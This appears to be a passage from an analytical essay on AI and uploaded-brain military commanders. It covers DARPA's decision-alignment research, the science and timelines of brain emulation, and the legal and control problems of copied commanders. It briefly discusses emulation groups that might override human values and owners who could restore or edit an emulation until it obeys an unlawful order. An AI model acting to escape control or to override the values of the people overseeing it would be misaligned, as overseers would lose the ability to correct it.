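DARPA has studied imitation more carefully in a programme called In the Moment, which began with battlefield medicine. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) starts from the fact that two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation when there is no agreed right answer. The programme borrowed a method from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ. There, a computer's outline counts as comparable to an expert's if it falls within the range of outlines experts have drawn. The programme likewise compares an algorithm's choices with those of trusted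 people.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four priorities among 64 military medical staff, including how much they favoured patients from their own unit and how much they valued personal safety. The participants then judged the decisions of AI systems whose priorities were close to or far from their own. They chose an AI aligned with them over a baseline AI 85% of the time. Similarity was more weakly linked to trust ratings, with a correlation of about 0.23, and explained only around 5% of their variation.

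The experiment shows whom people prefer to delegate to, but they may not prefer the best decision-maker. A medic who unfairly favours his own unit will probably like an AI that does the same, and a colonel might trust a planning agent because it shares his blind spots. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes a related trial that the laboratory ran in October 2025. An AI played a lead medic, and participants learned only afterwards that it was not a person. The article gives no results.

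The programme's second phase began in April 2025 with a bolder aim. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by the contractor Kitware, describes this aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation" and says the phase extends the work to cybersecurity. If an army gave such a system authority over soldiers, the system would be an AI commander, however closely its priorities matched a human officer's.

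Editing a sentence can be enough to change those priorities. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a language model has to choose whom to treat first, a thief or a person who tried to stop him. When instructed to give weight to moral merit, it chooses the person who tried to stop the thief. China's virtual commander also had an adjustable temperament.

### What an emulation would need

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a diary to explain the difference between imitation and emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary can learn the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that produced the diary, so it would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. In the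 report's terms, the diary model is a simulation because it matches a person's output without working as the person's brain does.

The same distinction matters in battle. D6.1 might sound like Neal on any subject he had written about, but if refugees filled the road to the ford and he had never written about refugees, its response would be a guess. An emulation of Neal would work out what to do as he would, and would make the same mistakes.

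Some people use the word emulation more loosely. One method proposed in LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* is to build a model from a person's writings and personality tests, which is very nearly how Eads built D6.1. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, D6.1 would not be an emulation however much writing it was built from.

To emulate a brain, engineers would have to record its activity while its owner was alive, map its neurons and connections, and build a working model from the recordings and the map. Present mapping methods destroy the brain, so engineers could upload a commander only after the commander had died. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors.

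A complete scan of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two trillion gigabytes. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, a factor of 128, would reduce the lower figure to about 16 billion gigabytes. The scan would also lack much of the information needed for an upload, because it shows where neurons touch but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly they affect one another. Recordings from the living brain could fill in some of this, but nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. In mammals this may stay impossible for a long time, so engineers would have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules.

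For small brains, computing power is the least serious of the three problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics processor holds. Simulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

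### From a fly to a human

The neuron counts in the table come from the web edition of the emulation report, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete wiring maps of both sexes; models that predict some feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; a fully corrected map still to come |
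| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex mapped; models of single regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre scanned, less than a millionth of the brain |

Published neuron counts differ for the fly in the table. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest map of any animal so far, a male fly with more than 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. By either count, a human brain has more than 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

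In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head and fed, and claimed that a complete emulation of a fly's brain was controlling the body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model rested on a 2024 paper, and that Eon hadn't released the new part, which connected the model to the body. In the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, Сизов separates what scientists had measured in that model from what they had assumed. A map of the fly's brain supplied the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. A program predicted which chemical each contact used, and the modelers gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of each one. When researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, some were right and some were wrong.

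A wiring map also doesn't show how connections between neurons change with learning. A colonel modelled from such a map alone might recognise his battalion commanders but forget each report soon after hearing it.

Forecasts for a human emulation are informed guesses at best. The Allen Institute reports an estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and probably a few decades for a human. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by the leader of the emulation report, gives a similar timeline for a human. It is optimistic mainly because mapping could become cheaper. A 2023 estimate for a mouse brain put the cost of human proofreading alone at $7 billion or more, but according to the essay, new methods could produce the whole map for $100 million. Researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do.

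An army might therefore have very capable AI long before it could upload anyone. It would then want an uploaded commander for trust rather than ability. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines a similar hope, that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking at a critical time in AI development.

### A week's wait for a reply

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of a world with emulations. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and most emulations to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that speed and copying could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of fast thinkers. Hanson is writing about an economy, but speed and copying would also change military command.

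Suppose the brigade's colonel is an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. He asks a battalion whether the ford is clear, and the reply takes ten minutes, which feels to him like about seven days. He can choose a plan in less than two seconds, where a human colonel would need half an hour, but the ten hours that the brigade needs to move its soldiers and guns feel to him like fourteen months.

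He could usefully spend the seven days thinking through everything that might have gone wrong at the ford. But he would have no new facts, and over that time he could become convinced by a misleading report. The obvious remedy is to slow him to normal speed whenever he deals with people, which is much of a brigade commander's work.

Running fast would also age him. In a month of fighting he would live through about 82 years, and nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sound for that long. Hanson expects emulations to become set in their ways with experience and eventually retire in favour of younger copies. To keep the colonel it had trained, an army would have to restart him often from a saved copy, and each new copy would remember nothing of the war after that save.

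### Twelve colonels

Copying would let the army put the same uploaded colonel in twelve headquarters. For the first few minutes the copies would understand one another perfectly, which human officers have never managed under mission command, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an enemy deception, such as the decoy guns near the bridge, has a 20% chance of fooling any one commander. If twelve commanders judge it independently, the chance that it fools all of them is 0.2^12, or about 4 in a billion, and a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Twelve identical copies of one commander with the same information reach the same conclusion, so the deception fools all twelve 20% of the time, and a vote among them doesn't reduce that chance.

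Real commanders would fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, because human officers share schools and doctrine, and copies of one colonel begin to differ as soon as they see different things. Copies are the better choice if a single deceived commander is enough to lose the battle, since the chance that at least one of twelve independent people falls for the trick is 93%. But for any task where the commanders check one another's judgement, an army should want different people.

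Backups would protect an army from losing a good commander to a single shell. Hanson's emulations live in a few very dense cities, and Scientific American points out that a few big bombs could destroy them all. An army would presumably store its backups in several places, but each extra copy would give the enemy another chance to steal one. An enemy that had a colonel's backup could run it on its own computers, test plans of attack on it, and learn how the colonel would respond to each before attacking his brigade.

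In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that the danger depends largely on computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but could upset the balance between states if computing power is easy to steal, because an attacker could use stolen machines to run more emulations working for him. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. Computers have become much faster since 2013.

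### Choosing the loyal copies

Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), expects competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the good of the group. Unlike a person facing death in battle, a copy facing deletion may feel that it would lose only a few hours of memory, because a thousand others share its goals. Such a group could cooperate far better than any company or army of people. Its owner could also regularly restart its members from a saved state that had passed loyalty tests, leaving them little time to change their minds.

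Shulman thinks these groups could override human values, but could also solve problems of cooperation between states. For an army, the traits its owner tests for matter most. Suppose a ministry runs 1,000 officers' emulations through a simulated order to arrest the members of parliament, and 950 refuse. A ministry that wanted lawful commanders would copy some of those who refused, while one planning a coup would copy some of the 50 who obeyed. Either could fill every command post in the army with copies of the officers it picked. More generally, according to LessWrong, the values of the most-copied emulations would come to dominate.

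Human armies select for loyalty too, through schools and promotion boards. The process takes decades and is imperfect, and the people they pick can still act unexpectedly.

### Who holds the commission

The law of war describes a commander as "a person responsible for his subordinates", and its drafters were thinking of living people. No country is known to treat an emulation as a person, but a court might still find that an emulation fits the purpose of the phrase better than an AI does. An emulation of a colonel would know what a war crime was, could discipline the soldiers under it, and might fear prison. If it is conscious, the argument that nobody can punish a machine is much weaker.

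American rules would be a more immediate obstacle. Under Army regulations, the colonel's command passes to someone else when he dies, and current scanning methods would require him to be dead. Congress would have to create a new kind of commission for the upload.

If an army started twelve copies of an uploaded colonel at eight in the morning, all twelve would remember taking the oath and sincerely believe they were the colonel, so it would be unclear which one held the commission. Since a brigade can have only one commander, the army would need to register one running copy as the officer and either treat the others as staff or give them commissions of their own. If the registered copy's computer burned at noon, a human deputy who had followed the whole battle would often be a better successor than a copy restored from the morning's backup, which would have missed four hours of fighting.

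Suppose one of an uploaded commander's twelve copies orders the artillery to fire on refugees at noon. The other eleven might well have given the same order in its place, which is a good reason to remove them from command, but courts punish people for what they do, and these copies have done nothing. A copy made from the guilty one at one o'clock is a harder case because it remembers giving the order. Treating it as innocent would let a criminal escape punishment by copying himself and deleting the original, but treating it as guilty would mean that a hundred such copies could all be imprisoned for one crime.

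Punishment would need new rules as well. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could serve a ten-year sentence in under four days. A general who wanted to protect himself could also delete the guilty copy and restore one saved before the crime, which could truthfully say that it knew nothing about the crime. The law would have to forbid deleting a commander until investigators had finished with it.

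Capturing an uploaded commander would raise similar problems. A prisoner of war has to give only his name, rank, date of birth and service number, and his captors may not force him to say more. Captors who held an emulation could search its memory without asking it anything. They could also copy it, question the copy and send the original home unharmed after the war. A backup that isn't running looks more like a captured document than a prisoner, but switching it on would create a prisoner. The simplest protection would be to treat every running copy as a separate prisoner and ban captors from running or copying backups.

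### The owner's power

An emulation's owner would have much more power over it than an army or a court has over a human colonel. The owner could alter the emulation's memories, which neither institution can do to the colonel, though the army can dismiss him and the court can jail him.

| What the owner can do | Nearest equivalent for a human officer | Effect on the commander's judgement |
|---|---|---|
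| Pause it | Relief from command | Slight, if another officer openly takes over |
| Delete it | Execution without trial | Fear may make it obey, unless it cares little about losing one copy |
| Restore a backup and repeat the order | None | Its refusals stop mattering |
| Edit it | None, though secretly changing the colonel's ranking implant would come close | It may sincerely want whatever the owner wants |

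The third power, restoring an uploaded officer from a backup, lets a general retry an unlawful order until the officer accepts it. Suppose an uploaded colonel would refuse such an order nine times out of ten, depending on how the general words it. After each refusal, the general can restore the colonel from a backup made before the conversation and try different words. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give the general a 90% chance of at least one acceptance. At 1,000 times human speed, 22 half-hour conversations take about 40 seconds. The colonel who finally agrees does so sincerely and has no memory of the earlier refusals.

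If a general could search for the words that would make an emulated colonel agree to an order, the emulation would not be an independent commander, even if it reproduced the colonel's brain perfectly. The general would make the decision, and the colonel's agreement would add nothing. Editing the emulation would be worse, because the general could make it agree without searching for the right words.

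This could change if the general couldn't edit or restart the emulation. For example, a court might hold the keys, and a log that the army couldn't alter might record every copy, pause and restart. Somebody would still need the power to repair a damaged emulation, and could misuse it. Splitting that power between rival institutions would make the uploaded colonel about as independent as a human officer whose promotion depends on his superiors, and armies already accept that degree of dependence.

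### Whether it is the colonel

In *Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the original. On the first question, he imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time with parts that do the same job, so that the person behaves normally throughout. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to fade or suddenly go out without the person noticing or saying anything, which he finds hard to believe. He concludes that a good enough upload would probably be conscious. Other philosophers deny that any computer program could be conscious, and Scientific American treats the uncertainty as a reason not to upload people at all.

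The second question, whether the emulation would be the same person, is harder. If a scanner left the colonel unharmed, he could get up from the table and see an emulation with all his memories on the screen. He would plainly still be the colonel, so the emulation would have to be someone else. If the scanner had killed him, the emulation would be exactly the same, and it seems strange that his death should turn it into him. Chalmers counters with gradual replacement of the brain, in which a person seems to survive each small step and therefore seems to survive the whole process. He is more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement than a scan that destroys the brain, but present methods point only towards destructive scans.

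The case for counting an emulation as a human commander doesn't depend on whether it is the same person as the colonel who was uploaded. That question would matter much more to his widow and creditors than to his division, which needs someone who can judge an order, refuse it if it is criminal and answer for it afterwards. A conscious emulation with the colonel's knowledge and conscience could do all of this as a new officer, even if the colonel was dead.

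The strongest objections to uploaded commanders concern consciousness and control. If the emulation feels nothing, locking it up punishes nobody, and in that respect it is no better than an AI commander. If its owner can rewrite it, it can't be relied on to refuse orders. An army could fix the problem of control with good institutions, but nobody has a test for consciousness. Asking the emulation whether it feels anything wouldn't help much, since Eads could have made D6.1 say that it felt the full weight of command by adding one line to its instructions.
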